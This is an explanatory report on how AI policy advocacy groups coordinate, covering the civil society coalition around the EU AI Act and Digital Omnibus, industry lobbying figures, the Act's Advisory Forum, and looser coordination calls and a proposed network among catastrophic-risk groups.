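# How AI Policy Advocacy Groups Coordinate Across Organisations, and the Shared Services They Need

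## Who campaigns on AI policy, and what counts as a coalition?

AI policy advocates try to change the rules that governments set for artificial intelligence. They draft proposals, brief officials, bring court cases, run petitions and hold protests. Companies that build AI do a great deal of this work through their own lobbyists and trade associations. Outside the companies, non-profit organisations do it, many with only a handful of staff for the subject. In Europe, much of their effort has gone into the EU AI Act, a 2024 law that bans some uses of AI and regulates others by level of risk. The law affects policing, hiring, consumer products and the most powerful AI models, so it attracts organisations that otherwise have little to do with one another. Many of them cooperate, through arrangements that range from a regular phone call to a permanent office with staff.

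### The kinds of group

Rights groups work mainly on harms that AI already causes, such as surveillance, discrimination and loss of privacy. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties is one. Its Enforce unit has investigated how Irish public bodies buy and use AI, and it presses regulators to apply the AI Act. In the European AI & Society Fund's *Grantee Database* the unit appears with a €200,000 grant over two years. (The fund is a pooled fund: several foundations pay into it and it makes grants under one strategy.)

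Trade unions campaign on AI in the workplace, where software now allocates shifts, rates workers and sometimes dismisses them. Britain's App Drivers and Couriers Union fought Uber and Ola at the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, where drivers fired by an automated system won access in 2023 to the data the companies held on their work. The case appears in *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying watchdogs Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. Consumer groups look at AI as a product that people buy. ANEC, which represents consumers in the writing of European technical standards, has an AI taskforce.

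Catastrophic-risk groups work mainly on large-scale or existential dangers from advanced AI, and they disagree with many rights groups about which harms matter most. One such group, ControlAI, lobbies politicians in Britain and the United States about the risk of human extinction. Think tanks supply research and argument, and some use it to lobby. The Ada Lovelace Institute in London, for example, has funding to press its proposals on the EU institutions as they implement the AI Act. Grassroots campaigns rely on members of the public. PauseAI, the best known, organises peaceful protests calling for a halt to the development of more powerful systems.

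The labels overlap. The Ada Lovelace Institute receives money from a fund whose grantees are mostly rights groups, and it also appears on lists of organisations in AI safety, the usual name for the field that catastrophic-risk groups belong to.

### How many there are

Nobody has a good total for the organisations that campaign on AI policy. *AI Safety Landscape & Strategic Gaps* (Dickens, 2025), a review that the research organisation Rethink Priorities commissioned, comes closest. It looked at 34 areas of work and identified 77 organisations. Michael Dickens, who has no background in policy, spent three months on the review. He limited it to advocacy against extinction risk from AI and work to make advanced AI go well for animals. The count therefore leaves out trade unions and consumer bodies, and rights groups as such.

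Only a small share of the organisations in Dickens's chosen field lobby. He names seven that talk to policymakers about existential risk, and says some of them have the equivalent of one full-time person or less doing it. He also cites an estimate by the advocate Jason Green-Lowe, based on LinkedIn data, that AI governance researchers outnumber advocates by three to one.

A second count gives a similar result. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) put the non-technical side of AI safety at 49 organisations and about 500 full-time staff. That total includes the EU's AI Office, with 50 people, the UK government's AI Security Institute, with 25, and policy staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Only nine entries are labelled "advocacy", with 79 staff between them. The staffing numbers are rough, with possible errors in both directions. A researcher at a Cambridge centre listed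 with 25 people replied that perhaps a quarter of them work on the subject, while other readers pointed to dozens of missing organisations.

Newer maps are broader but do not establish the total. *Map of AI Safety v2*, which replaced a 2023 original, sorts the safety field into 16 categories, one of which is advocacy. *Mapping the U.S. AI Policy Landscape*, a trial version from 2026, is more useful for seeing who else is involved. It lists unions, creative guilds and rights groups alongside AI companies, congressional offices and investors, but it covers only the United States and gives no total. A cautious estimate is several dozen catastrophic-risk organisations worldwide, with fewer than a hundred staff who mainly campaign. Rights groups, unions and consumer bodies with some interest in AI are probably more numerous, but they are harder to count because AI is seldom their only issue. The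 European Sex Workers' Rights Alliance, for example, now has a grant to work on the AI Act alongside its other work.

### Four forms of cooperation

A coalition is a set of organisations that act together on a shared policy demand while remaining independent. Much useful cooperation is looser than this, and some is closer.

Exchanging information is the loosest form of coordination. People working on the same law tell each other which politician is wavering, when a draft is due and what an official let slip. They need no common demand, so this is not yet a coalition, though coalitions often grow out of it. A joint letter, which a few groups draft and many sign, goes one step further. Dickens thinks letters and petitions are relatively easy to produce, that the main difficulty is finding signatories who bring credibility, and that each new letter or petition is worth less than the last. A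 badly assembled letter lacks that credibility. In 2024 Meta coordinated an open letter called "EU needs AI" in the name of European business. According to LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), written with Corporate Europe Observatory, at least a third of the letter's supporters worked for Meta, received money from it or had a close partnership with it.

A campaign coalition has a demand, a division of labour and a nominal end date, usually the final vote on a law. Some coalitions work outside the EU. According to the European AI & Society Fund (2023), AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group in Berlin, helped coordinate civil society organisations' input to negotiators at the Council of Europe, a separate human rights body with a wider membership. Coalitions can also outlast their planned end date. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of rights groups,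 still co-leads Protect Not Surveil, a coalition against the use of experimental AI on minority communities, well after the AI Act passed.

EDRi is a network organisation, the tightest form. A network organisation is a standing body with members, rules and paid staff, called the secretariat, who help the members act together. It can start a coalition, join one or lend it people, but it is not itself a coalition. Some arrangements fall between the two. The Good Lobby Italy, for example, is a campaign group with its own mission that also coordinates an Italian Digital Human Rights Network. This makes it a convener, the party that calls the others together and runs the meetings.

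The usual terms look like this, though any particular coalition may depart from them.

| Form | Time | Money | Freedom to speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging information | A regular call and some messages | None | Complete, apart from keeping confidences |
| Joint letter | A few hours to read and approve a draft, often at short notice | None for signatories; staff time for the drafters | Complete outside the letter, but the group must stand behind words that others chose |
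| Campaign coalition | Meetings, drafting and lobbying for months or years | Mostly staff time, sometimes a share of costs | The group keeps its own voice but should not undercut the shared demand while the campaign lasts |
| Network organisation | Working groups and general meetings, with no end date | Often a membership fee | The secretariat can speak in the network's name, and members live with positions they would have worded differently |

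Small groups usually lack time rather than money, because the same person attends the coalition's meetings, writes the group's briefings and answers journalists. Limits on what a group can say become a problem only when the coalition has to choose between positions. If a group wants an outright ban on some use of AI but its coalition has settled on asking for safeguards, the group can argue for the ban in public and weaken its partners, or keep quiet and leave its supporters wondering what happened to the demand.

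### Where a group can influence an EU law

Campaigners need different skills at each stage of an EU law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes the proposal, usually after consultations and workshops. The European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, where national ministers sit, then each draft amendments. Campaigners suggest wording to sympathetic members of parliament and brief national ministries. Negotiators from the three institutions then settle their differences in closed meetings known as trilogues, so influence depends on knowing a negotiator who will take a call. Once the law has passed, the Commission issues guidelines on how to interpret it, standards bodies write technical specifications that companies can follow to show that they comply, and regulators and courts enforce it.

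Companies have the most influence at the start of lawmaking. In November 2025 the Commission proposed loosening several digital laws in a package called the Digital Omnibus, and the part that amends the AI Act has been in force since July 2026. While drafting the package, the Commission held five "reality check" workshops. Of the 138 people who attended, LobbyControl counts 114 from companies and 9 from civil society organisations. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared the proposals with industry position papers and found close matches. One draft article would let companies treat training AI on personal data as a "legitimate interest", which removes the need for consent. Two trade associations, CCIA and DigitalEurope, had asked for legal backing on that point. The matches do not prove that lobbying caused the text, since the Commission had its own reasons for wanting lighter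 rules. The two groups themselves attribute the change on automated decisions more to insurers than to technology companies.

The late stages are duller and easier to neglect. ANEC's staff and experts take part in JTC 21, the European committee that writes AI standards, where few other groups represent consumers. In a comment on Dickens's review, a member of an OECD working group on AI wrote that large companies employ people whose whole job is to sit in standards bodies, while civil society sends academics and campaigners who fit the meetings in around teaching, management and fundraising. The commenter added that the same tired people attend all of them. Funders have noticed the shift towards the later stages. Most of the nine grants dated January 2026 in the European AI & Society Fund's database pay for work on guidelines, standards, complaints or court cases under existing laws.

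### What the industry spends

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported in January 2026 that the digital industry spends €151 million a year on lobbying the EU institutions. The total was €97 million in 2021, and the €113 million figure that is still cited comes from Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobby power in Brussels continues to grow* (2023). The number of companies and associations behind this spending rose from 651 in 2023 to the 733 that TechCentral.ie (2025) reported. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* reports that the number of lobbyists rose from 699 to 890 full-time posts.

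In June 2026, LobbyControl published a smaller figure for technology lobbying, €73 million, but this does not mean that spending fell. LobbyControl counted only the 23 companies and associations that declare €1 million or more. Meta alone declares over €10 million.

These totals cover every digital issue, including AI. Companies declare the amounts themselves, in a register with few staff to check it. The two watchdogs, which campaign for tighter lobbying rules, suspect some large lobby groups of declaring too little. They also found at least 16 declarations of €1 million or more that looked implausibly high. Still, the gap between the two sides is too large for bad data to explain. The nine January 2026 grants total about €1.14 million over two years, or about €570,000 a year. Meta's declared budget is more than seventeen times that yearly amount, although the grants come from one funder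 and are not the groups' whole income.

Access to the staff of EU commissioners has moved in the same direction. Non-governmental organisations had 22% of meetings during Ursula von der Leyen's first term as Commission president and have 16% in her second. Companies and business associations together had 69% in 2025. Companies also pool their effort through these associations. A member of DigitalEurope, for example, can make a request itself and have the association repeat it on behalf of the industry.

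Small groups cannot match their opponents' spending even by joining forces, and they may not need to. *Lobbying and Policy Change*, a 2009 book on American lobbying cited by Dickens, found that most factors could not predict who won. One of the better predictors was how many former government policymakers a side employed as lobbyists. Coverage is the stronger reason to pool resources. A group with one policy officer can follow amendments in Parliament or sit on a standards committee, but can hardly do both, and either job leaves little time to keep up with events in 27 national capitals.

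## How have European civil society groups coordinated on the EU AI Act?

The coalition that formed around the AI Act is the best-documented one on AI policy. The Commission proposed the law on 21 April 2021, the groups issued their first joint demands seven months later, and they were still working together when the EU amended the Act in July 2026. Most of the record consists of the groups' own statements and of reports to members and funders. It is good evidence of how they organised but less reliable on what they changed.

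### The 2021 statement

Ten organisations drafted the first common position, published on 30 November 2021. EDRi and Access Now, an international digital rights group, worked with AlgorithmWatch, ANEC and three national digital rights groups: Panoptykon Foundation in Poland, epicenter.works in Austria and Bits of Freedom in the Netherlands. The other three came from outside digital policy: the European Disability Forum; Fair Trials, which works on criminal justice; and PICUM, a network that defends undocumented migrants.

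*An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights*, which Amnesty International published in 2021, sets out nine goals, detailed mostly as amendments to numbered articles. The Commission's draft placed most duties on the companies that develop AI systems. The civil society groups also wanted duties for organisations that use them, such as police forces and welfare offices. Before using a high-risk system, these organisations would have to assess its effect on fundamental rights and enter the results in a public EU database. People affected would gain rights to an explanation and a remedy, and public interest organisations could complain to the regulator. The groups also asked for a longer list of banned uses and a way to extend it as technology changed. They objected to the Commission's estimate that each member state would need only 1 to 25 full-time staff to enforce the law.

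Several goals match the speciality of one drafter. The obvious sources are the European Disability Forum for the demand that all AI systems be accessible, ANEC for the goal on technical standards, Fair Trials for the ban on crime prediction, and PICUM for the ban on profiling migrants. Each specialist got its demand into a text with more than a hundred signatories, and in return backed other goals that it would probably not have campaigned for alone.

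Counts of the signatories differ, presumably because organisations kept joining. The text itself gives 114, Pingen's *Civil Society Organisations Call for Prioritisation of Fundamental Rights in AIA* (2022) gives 115, and EDRi's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021) gives EDRi and 119 others. They included Human Rights Watch, the App Drivers and Couriers Union, the service workers' union federation UNI Europa, and the Future of Life Institute, which works mainly on catastrophic risk. A note under the list calls the text a "baseline agreement" and leaves signatories free to hold more specific or more extensive positions, which eased the usual worry about signing someone else's wording.

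A joint text is slow to change once many organisations have approved it. In the week before publication, information leaked that the Council planned to narrow the law's definition of AI so much that many harmful systems might fall outside it. Access Now and AlgorithmWatch warned about this. The joint text's nine goals do not mention the definition, so Access Now raised the issue in its own press release, *The EU Needs An Artificial Intelligence Act That Protects Fundamental Rights*.

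### Reclaim Your Face and Protect Not Surveil

Two campaigns with narrower aims ran alongside the general coalition. EDRi's Reclaim Your Face campaign opposes biometric mass surveillance, the tracking of people in public places by their faces or bodies. Access Now ran Ban Biometric Surveillance. Both organisations wanted the Act to prohibit remote biometric identification, the recognition of people at a distance, usually by face, either live or later from recordings.

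Reclaim Your Face also tried to build public pressure through a European Citizens' Initiative, a petition that obliges the Commission to respond if a million people sign. It closed in 2022 far short of that number. The campaign did better inside Parliament. Brando Benifei, one of the two members who led Parliament's work on the Act, has acknowledged both campaigns' role, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *Impact report* (2023). The report summarises what 16 of the fund's grantees reported about their own work.

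The Protect Not Surveil campaign deals with migration and policing. Its coordinators were EDRi, Access Now, PICUM and the Refugee Law Lab, a research group at York University in Canada. In December 2022 the four groups, 163 other organisations and 29 individuals published a statement on the rights of migrants and other marginalised people (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2022). Running a separate campaign probably made it easier to recruit refugee and anti-racism groups that had no reason to follow the whole law. The campaign still writes material with EDRi.

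Partners from outside digital policy helped the coalition respond to technology companies' claim that emotion recognition, software that infers feelings from faces or voices, helps autistic people. Access Now, working with EDRi, contacted the European Disability Forum and the European Council of Autistic People, which doubted that such tools were needed or could work. The coalition included the autistic organisation's comments in its position on the Act. A digital rights group could have made the technical objection alone, but lawmakers had less reason to trust it on what autistic people wanted.

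### Defending Parliament's position in 2023

Parliament's committees voted in May 2023 for new bans and stronger duties on users of AI, and the full Parliament adopted them in June. As Computer Weekly's *Civil society groups call on EU to put human rights at centre* (2023) pointed out, this was only a mandate for negotiation. Parliament still had to settle its differences with the Council, which had its own version, in trilogues.

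The groups published a second joint letter in July 2023, as the negotiations began. Thirteen organisations drafted it, eight of which had also drafted the 2021 statement. The five newcomers included Amnesty International, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which works on the legal conditions for civil society. The letter lists 150 signatories, a few of them twice.

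The new letter, which Amnesty International published as *EU Trilogues* (2023), is narrower and concentrates on points in dispute. It groups the demands under rights for affected people, limits on state surveillance, and resistance to lobbying by large technology companies. The groups wanted negotiators to reject the Council's exemption for national security and to remove an extra step in classifying high-risk systems that would let developers judge for themselves whether their products were risky enough to regulate. They also asked for clear obligations on providers of general-purpose AI, so that small firms building on a large model would not have to take on duties better suited to the model's maker.

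The second letter left out some of the 2021 goals, including those on technical standards and on reporting the resources that AI consumes. Some groups named in 2021 are also missing from it, including the Future of Life Institute, UNI Europa and ANEC, which neither drafted nor signed it. Their absence does not prove that they disagreed, since a group may have missed the deadline or moved on to other work. ANEC already had a partial win, because Parliament's text provided for civil society to take part in setting standards.

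Secrecy made it harder for civil society groups to contribute in the last months of negotiations. Statewatch's *Civil society calls for rights to be prioritised* described the closed talks as an extra barrier, and grantees told the European AI & Society Fund that the Council was opaque and closed to them. The groups therefore concentrated on Parliament, which already agreed with them. Before a negotiating session on 24 October, Access Now, EDRi, the Border Violence Monitoring Network and nine others wrote to Benifei and his co-lead, Dragoş Tudorache. The letter, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre also archived, urged the two to defend Parliament's position on policing, migration and national security.

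### How the work is divided

EDRi is central to this activity and coordinated the AI Act coalition jointly with Access Now. According to EDRi's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the network had 47 members, 12 affiliates and 9 observers at the end of 2025, across 28 countries and several international organisations. Its Brussels office had 20 staff in April 2026. Seven worked on policy, covering issues including AI, encryption and platform regulation.

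Seven people cannot follow one law in detail alongside all their other work, so members do much of the specialist work through working groups. The AI core group, which has 20 active members and some close allies from outside the network, drafts common positions that a much wider circle of organisations signs. Most signatories never attend a drafting meeting, but they can rely on specialists to have checked the text, and their signatures give it more weight.

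The core group and the Brussels office supply other organisations with several kinds of help:

- **Answering guides.** The Commission consults the public through long questionnaires that few small organisations have time to study. For the consultation on high-risk systems, EDRi and Protect Not Surveil wrote a guide that partners used to raise the same demands in their own replies. EDRi produced a similar guide on data retention, which its German member Digitale Gesellschaft translated, and EDRi reports that more than 1,000 people in Germany then took part.
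- **Webinars.** When the Commission invited applications to the Act's Advisory Forum, the core group ran a session on how to apply.
- **Joint legal analysis.** In 2025 Hungary moved to use facial recognition at Pride marches. EDRi, ECNL, the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe and ILGA-Europe, an LGBTI network, worked together against it, with a legal analysis of why this breached the AI Act. They took the argument to the Commission and to members of Parliament.
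- **Publicity.** EDRi ran its billboard campaign in Brussels in November 2025 with the campaign groups Avaaz, WeMove and People vs Big Tech, which have more experience of mass mobilisation.

National members work on matters the Brussels office cannot reach. Danes je nov dan in Slovenia campaigned successfully for a public register of AI systems. In Greece, Homo Digitalis started a national coalition on AI and human rights. Politiscope in Croatia repeatedly asked to join the working groups preparing national rules under the AI Act. The ombudsperson, the data protection authority and even industry representatives supported the request, but the government still refused.

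The arrangement has strained the groups involved. Panoptykon's policy staff spent more time on the Act than they had planned, and other groups found that responding to industry lobbying displaced their own projects. An earlier summary of grantee reports by the European AI Fund (later renamed the European AI & Society Fund) found that partners trusted each other strongly but had difficulty involving groups with different interests and levels of expertise. EDRi also passes small grants to its members, some of which fund this kind of work.

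### What the groups asked for and what they got

The table sets the main demands of 2021 and 2023 against Parliament's position and the law that the EU adopted in 2024.

| Demand | Parliament, June 2023 | The AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban remote biometric identification in public places, live or from recordings, for everyone | Ban on live use and on most later use | Ban on live use by police, with exceptions such as the search for missing people or for suspects in serious crimes; police may search recordings under conditions |
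| Ban emotion recognition | Ban in policing, border control, workplaces and education | Ban in workplaces and education only, with medical and safety exceptions |
| Ban predictive policing of people and places | Ban | Ban only where a prediction about a person rests solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Ban profiling and forecasting tools in migration control | No ban, but more systems classed as high-risk | No ban; some uses count as high-risk |
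| Assessment of fundamental rights by all users of high-risk systems | Adopted | Applies to public bodies and some private users |
| Public register of where high-risk AI is in use | Adopted for public authorities | Adopted for public authorities, but police and migration entries stay hidden from the public |
| Right to complain to a regulator, and to a remedy | Right to complain adopted | Anyone may complain; no separate right to a remedy in court |
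| No exemption for national security | No exemption | Exemption |
| No self-assessment of whether a system is high-risk | Self-assessment, with notice to the regulator | Self-assessment, which developers must document and register |
| Obligations on providers of general-purpose AI | Adopted | Adopted, with more duties for the most powerful models |

The groups lost the most ground between the second and third columns on policing, migration and security. Interior ministries care a great deal about these subjects, and their governments were on the other side of the negotiations. Grantees named lobbying by police and security bodies as one of their main obstacles. Demands about transparency and process fared better, although the resulting rules usually applied to fewer organisations than the groups had wanted.

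It is harder to establish how much the groups influenced Parliament's position. EDRi told the European AI & Society Fund that "without this coalition there wouldn't be any of the achievements," but the fund pays for EDRi's work. The fund also published its list of successes in October 2023, two months before negotiators agreed the deal that removed or narrowed several of them.

There is less independent evidence of the coalition's influence. Parliament's text matches the groups' demands on many points, and Benifei's remarks are some evidence, although the fund is our source for them. But other bodies made similar demands. The EU's data protection authorities called in June 2021 for a general ban on recognising people in public places, five months before the joint statement, and Parliament passed a resolution against biometric mass surveillance by police that October. Reclaim Your Face was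 already running and may have influenced both. It is reasonable to think that the coalition strengthened and sharpened a position that many members of Parliament already leaned towards, but the record does not show that Parliament would have done nothing without it.

Narrow claims of influence are easier to believe. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties reported errors in the performance measures that the Commission was asking standards bodies to use, and the Commission corrected them. The fund says no other organisation had identified those errors, so there are few other explanations for the correction. The effects of complaints to regulators are even easier to trace. In 2020, Homo Digitalis complained about a €4 million project to let Greek police use facial recognition and check fingerprints during street stops, and in December 2025 the Greek data protection authority ruled the project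 unlawful. That ruling was based on data protection law, not the AI Act.

In February 2025, the Commission published its guidelines on banned practices. EDRi says that the 140-page document largely adopts its recommendations and resolves some of its main criticisms of the Act, including the blanket exemption for national security. This probably overstates what guidelines can do. They explain how the Commission interprets the law, but they do not bind the courts, and the exemption is still in the text. The Act's preamble already stated that a security system falls under the law once someone uses it for another purpose, such as ordinary policing. EDRi concedes that there is still no full ban on biometric mass surveillance and that protection at borders remains weak.

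Hungary showed that a ban achieves little if nobody enforces it. According to EDRi, the Commission had still not responded to the groups' analysis of facial recognition at Pride by the end of the year, though the Budapest march went ahead.

### The Digital Omnibus

By 2025, before most of the Act had taken effect, the groups were campaigning in larger numbers than ever to keep it unchanged.

The broadest letter had 470 signatories, including civil society organisations, trade unions and public interest groups. It opposed cuts to EU laws on labour, human rights, the environment and digital rights, so the AI Act was only one of the laws it covered. EDRi co-led this coalition and in October 2025 hosted a two-day summit where more than 100 delegates from across Europe worked on a shared strategy and narrative. When a draft of the Digital Omnibus then leaked, EDRi gathered over 130 organisations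 to urge the Commission not to reopen the core protections in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the ePrivacy rules on confidential communications, and the AI Act.

The Commission published the package on 19 November. Trucks carried billboards past its headquarters that day, calling on its president, Ursula von der Leyen, to stand up to American technology billionaires. EDRi judged that the lobbying had a modest effect, since the published text contained "only minor improvements" on the leak. This assessment is probably right, because it plays down the results of EDRi's own campaign. EDRi staff and the core group also met regularly throughout 2025 with the members of Parliament who had negotiated the original Act, to plan its defence.

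The amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026. Set against the request of the 130 organisations, it looks like this:

- **Leave the AI Act closed.** The EU reopened it, so the central demand failed.
- **Keep the protections for high-risk systems.** The duties remain in the law but start later. Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) gives the new dates. Rules for systems used in areas such as hiring, education and policing should have applied from 2 August 2026 and now apply from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. Rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, wait until 2 August 2028.
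- **Keep the transparency duties.** These largely survived. Since 2 August 2026, chatbot providers have had to make clear that users are dealing with a machine, and organisations that publish deepfakes have had to disclose them. Providers of generative systems already on the market got four extra months, until 2 December 2026, to add machine-readable marks to their output.
- **Leave the GDPR and ePrivacy rules alone.** The July regulation does not settle this, because the Commission put its changes to those laws in a separate proposal.

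The amended Act is also stricter in one respect, as from 2 December 2026 it bans AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026). The groups had asked the Commission to leave the Act alone, so this ban does not show that their campaign worked.

The delay affected one of the coalition's clearest gains, the duty to assess effects on fundamental rights. The groups first asked for these assessments in November 2021, and Parliament adopted a version of the idea, which was then included in the Act. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the duty now starts on 2 December 2027, six years after that request. The Commission is taking comments on a draft template for the assessments until 15 January 2027. The template still matters to the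 groups because a weak one could reduce the assessments to form-filling.

Nobody can say what the amendment would have looked like without the protests, but their scale alone seems to have had little effect. Political opinion had shifted towards lighter regulation, and the Commission had prepared its package in workshops where companies far outnumbered civil society groups.

### A seat on the Advisory Forum

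The Act gives civil society a formal way to advise on how the law works in practice. Its Advisory Forum, which also includes industry, start-ups and academics, advises the Commission and the AI Board, on which member states sit. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026), the Commission must also consult the forum when preparing requests for technical standards. The forum's membership has to balance commercial and non-commercial interests.

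Applications closed in September 2025, and then the Commission went quiet. ECNL coordinated a letter to the head of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the Act, and published it on 29 April 2026. Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* (2026) lists 30 organisations and 5 individuals as signatories. The core of the old coalition signed, including EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and Panoptykon. Other signatories included the European consumer organisation BEUC, the public service union federation EPSU and the European Council of Autistic People.

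They argued that without the Forum, officials mostly discussed the Act among themselves, and only groups close to Brussels had the contacts and knowledge needed to contribute. They also said that a small organisation cannot budget staff time for a body with no start date. ECNL's *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026) added that the Forum could have examined the Omnibus while it was still under negotiation.

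The Commission announced the Forum's members on 1 June, about five weeks after the letter. It may already have been close to choosing them, so the timing is weak evidence that the letter had an effect. By the time of the announcement, the Forum had missed most of the debate on the Omnibus, which became law eight weeks later.

The European Commission chose 174 members for the AI Act Advisory Forum from more than 700 applicants. Only 36 of them, about one-fifth, represent organisations registered as non-profits, according to ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), which treats this share as a failure of balance. The Czech technology site Lupa.cz, in *Česko bude mít hlas v poradním orgánu Unie k AI Actu*, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, DigitalEurope and the European car makers' association among the other members. The figure of 36 is a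 rough guide to the balance. It leaves out academics, who are also non-commercial, but it may overstate the share held by rights groups, because business associations often register as non-profits too.

ECNL's representative on the Forum, Karolina Iwanska, also sits on EDRi's board. ECNL has coordinated a group of human rights organisations and public interest researchers around the Forum, and on their behalf it sent the Commission recommendations for the Forum's rules of procedure. The members adopted those rules at their second meeting, on 16 November 2026, and elected two co-chairs for two-year terms. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* names Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, one of the organisations behind the April letter, as co-chair for non-commercial members. The co-chair for commercial members is Catarina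 Santos Nunes of the Portuguese AI company Starkdata. The Forum gives opinions when the Commission or the AI Board asks for them, and the AI Office has suggested AI companions and AI agents as possible first subjects.

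## How have groups worried about catastrophic AI risk coordinated?

Groups worried about catastrophic AI risk coordinate loosely, through regular calls between leaders, public statements that anyone can sign, and PauseAI, which has chapters in many countries. They have no equivalent of EDRi, whose office and working groups draft positions for dozens of members. Around 2024 a Berlin non-profit drew up a plan, with a budget, for a permanent network. Most of the evidence comes from event pages, funding applications and posts in which organisers ask for money. It is fairly reliable on what people set up, but much weaker on what those efforts achieved.

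### Recurring calls

The Center for Existential Safety, an American non-profit, offers a monthly Zoom call for leaders of organisations that work on threats to human survival, including AI, nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics. It also offers occasional calls for everyone in the field and separate ones for companies developing advanced AI. When it introduced itself in *Introducing Collective Action for Existential Safety*, the centre was still being set up and was looking for co-founders, volunteers and donors.

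In the Center for Existential Safety's *Existential Safety Strategy Coordination Call*, each attendee first gives a 15-to-60-second update on their organisation. The whole group then talks for 5 to 30 minutes, and people spend the remaining time in private small-group discussions. The rules are to be truthful, kind and collaborative, to respect privacy, and to keep to time. Leaders register with a work email address or a link to their organisation's team page so that the host can see whom they represent.

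Attendance in 2025 was modest. One call drew 26 people, and 23 had registered for another when the Center for Existential Safety listed the organisations they came from. Ten organisations appear on both of the centre's partial lists, among them PauseAI, the European Network for AI Safety and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, whose concern with democratic rights puts it closer to the rights groups. The rest included a university cybersecurity lab, an investment firm and two start-ups that did not give their names. Few of them lobby, so they had little lobbying to coordinate.

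Participants rated the calls 5 out of 5, and gave 8 out of 10 when asked whether other leaders should attend. The centre does not state how many people answered, and the ratings do not show whether the calls changed leaders' work. With 26 people present, the opening updates take 6 to 26 minutes, which leaves limited time to negotiate a common position.

The European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS) runs a shorter monthly call, usually on the last Tuesday, for field builders, the people who organise the courses, local groups and conferences that bring newcomers into AI safety. The sessions advertised for winter 2024–25 were 25 minutes long. ENAIS also publishes a newsletter and a directory. These services help people exchange information but don't involve joint demands.

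*A Distributed Approach to European AI Safety Coordination*, written in 2025 by a Zürich-based organiser, praises ENAIS but argues that it has too little money for its role and that the national organisations beneath it are too weak. It proposes starting with local groups, because people stay involved when they can meet in person and speak their own language. Successful local groups would grow into national organisations, which could introduce politicians to researchers and laboratories to one another. An international body would come last and pay for new groups in countries that have none. The model is the Good Food Institute, a non-profit promoting alternatives to meat, which seeds student groups with about $1,000 a year each.

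The organiser expected strong national organisations to coordinate more or less by default, since their leaders would meet at conferences. This is the weakest step in the argument, because leaders who know each other well may still want different things.

### The network that Future Matters proposed

Future Matters, a Berlin think tank and strategy consultancy that works on climate, AI and biosecurity, had already suggested a faster route, in which it would hire two people and build the international network directly. It posted the plan, *International AI Safety & Ethics Network*, on Manifund, a website where projects seek donations. The proposal is undated, but it gives the age of its model, Climate Action Network, as 35 years, which suggests it was written around 2024.

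Future Matters observed that think tanks, advocacy groups and social movements working on AI were multiplying without coordinating, even where their campaigns had the same goals. Its main example was the AI Safety Summit that the British government hosted in November 2023. Safety and ethics organisations, which correspond roughly to the catastrophic-risk groups and rights groups, could have arrived with a united set of principles for international regulation. Instead, governments and large AI companies dominated the media coverage. Future Matters thought the division between the two camps made this worse, because they competed for influence and opponents of regulation could exploit the split.

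Future Matters had four criticisms of earlier attempts at coordination. They involved few organisations or only one kind of work, such as communications. They rarely brought together groups working on AI safety and groups working on AI ethics. The organisations leading them usually had policy positions of their own, and the efforts lapsed after a few months or a single event. Future Matters presented itself as a neutral convener whose only position was that the world needed better protection from advanced AI, with civil society playing an essential part. Some of its staff had worked for Climate Action Network.

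The network was to have four functions:

- **Coordination of strategy, policy, communications and advocacy.** Members might agree positions and messages before a major international conference, or a plan lasting several years for changing policy in an important country.
- **Capacity building.** Small and new organisations would get training and support, with a possible programme for those in less wealthy countries.
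- **Confidential information sharing.** Members would have a private place to exchange what they knew.
- **Trust building.** Regular contact would make organisations more willing to rely on each other.

In the first year, Future Matters would ask potential members which services they wanted, recruit founding members, and start regular calls and meetings to identify shared goals. It expected most early members to come from the EU, Britain and the United States. Outreach would follow in Canada, India, Australia, the Middle East, Japan and South-East Asia, with first contacts in Latin America and Africa. Members would eventually pay dues scaled to their budgets, but Future Matters warned that, judging by other networks, dues would cover less than half of the costs.

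The budget for that first year was €300,000.

| Item | Cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Executive director of the network, salary and benefits | €150,000 | 50% |
| Member coordinator, salary and benefits | €94,000 | 31% |
| Managing director of Future Matters, one-fifth of full time | €20,000 | 7% |
| Overhead | €36,000 | 12% |
| **Total** | **€300,000** | **100%** |

More than four-fifths of the money would have paid for two people. The budget had no separate line for travel, events, translation or grants to members, although overhead might have covered a little of this. Two people can run calls, find common ground and chase replies, but they can't also supply a dozen organisations with legal analysis. Members would have had to do the substantive work themselves, much as EDRi's members do.

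Future Matters had raised €155,000 from individual donors, which left a gap of €145,000. The money raised was just enough to employ the director, and hiring the member coordinator depended on raising more.

Future Matters also set itself a target of roughly a dozen or more active organisations by the end of the first year, which it thought the network would need to be worth spinning out as an independent body. Recruiting that many was not ambitious, since the Center for Existential Safety's calls attracted more. Keeping them active would be harder, and Future Matters counted it as a failure if organisations joined, found little of use and stopped taking part.

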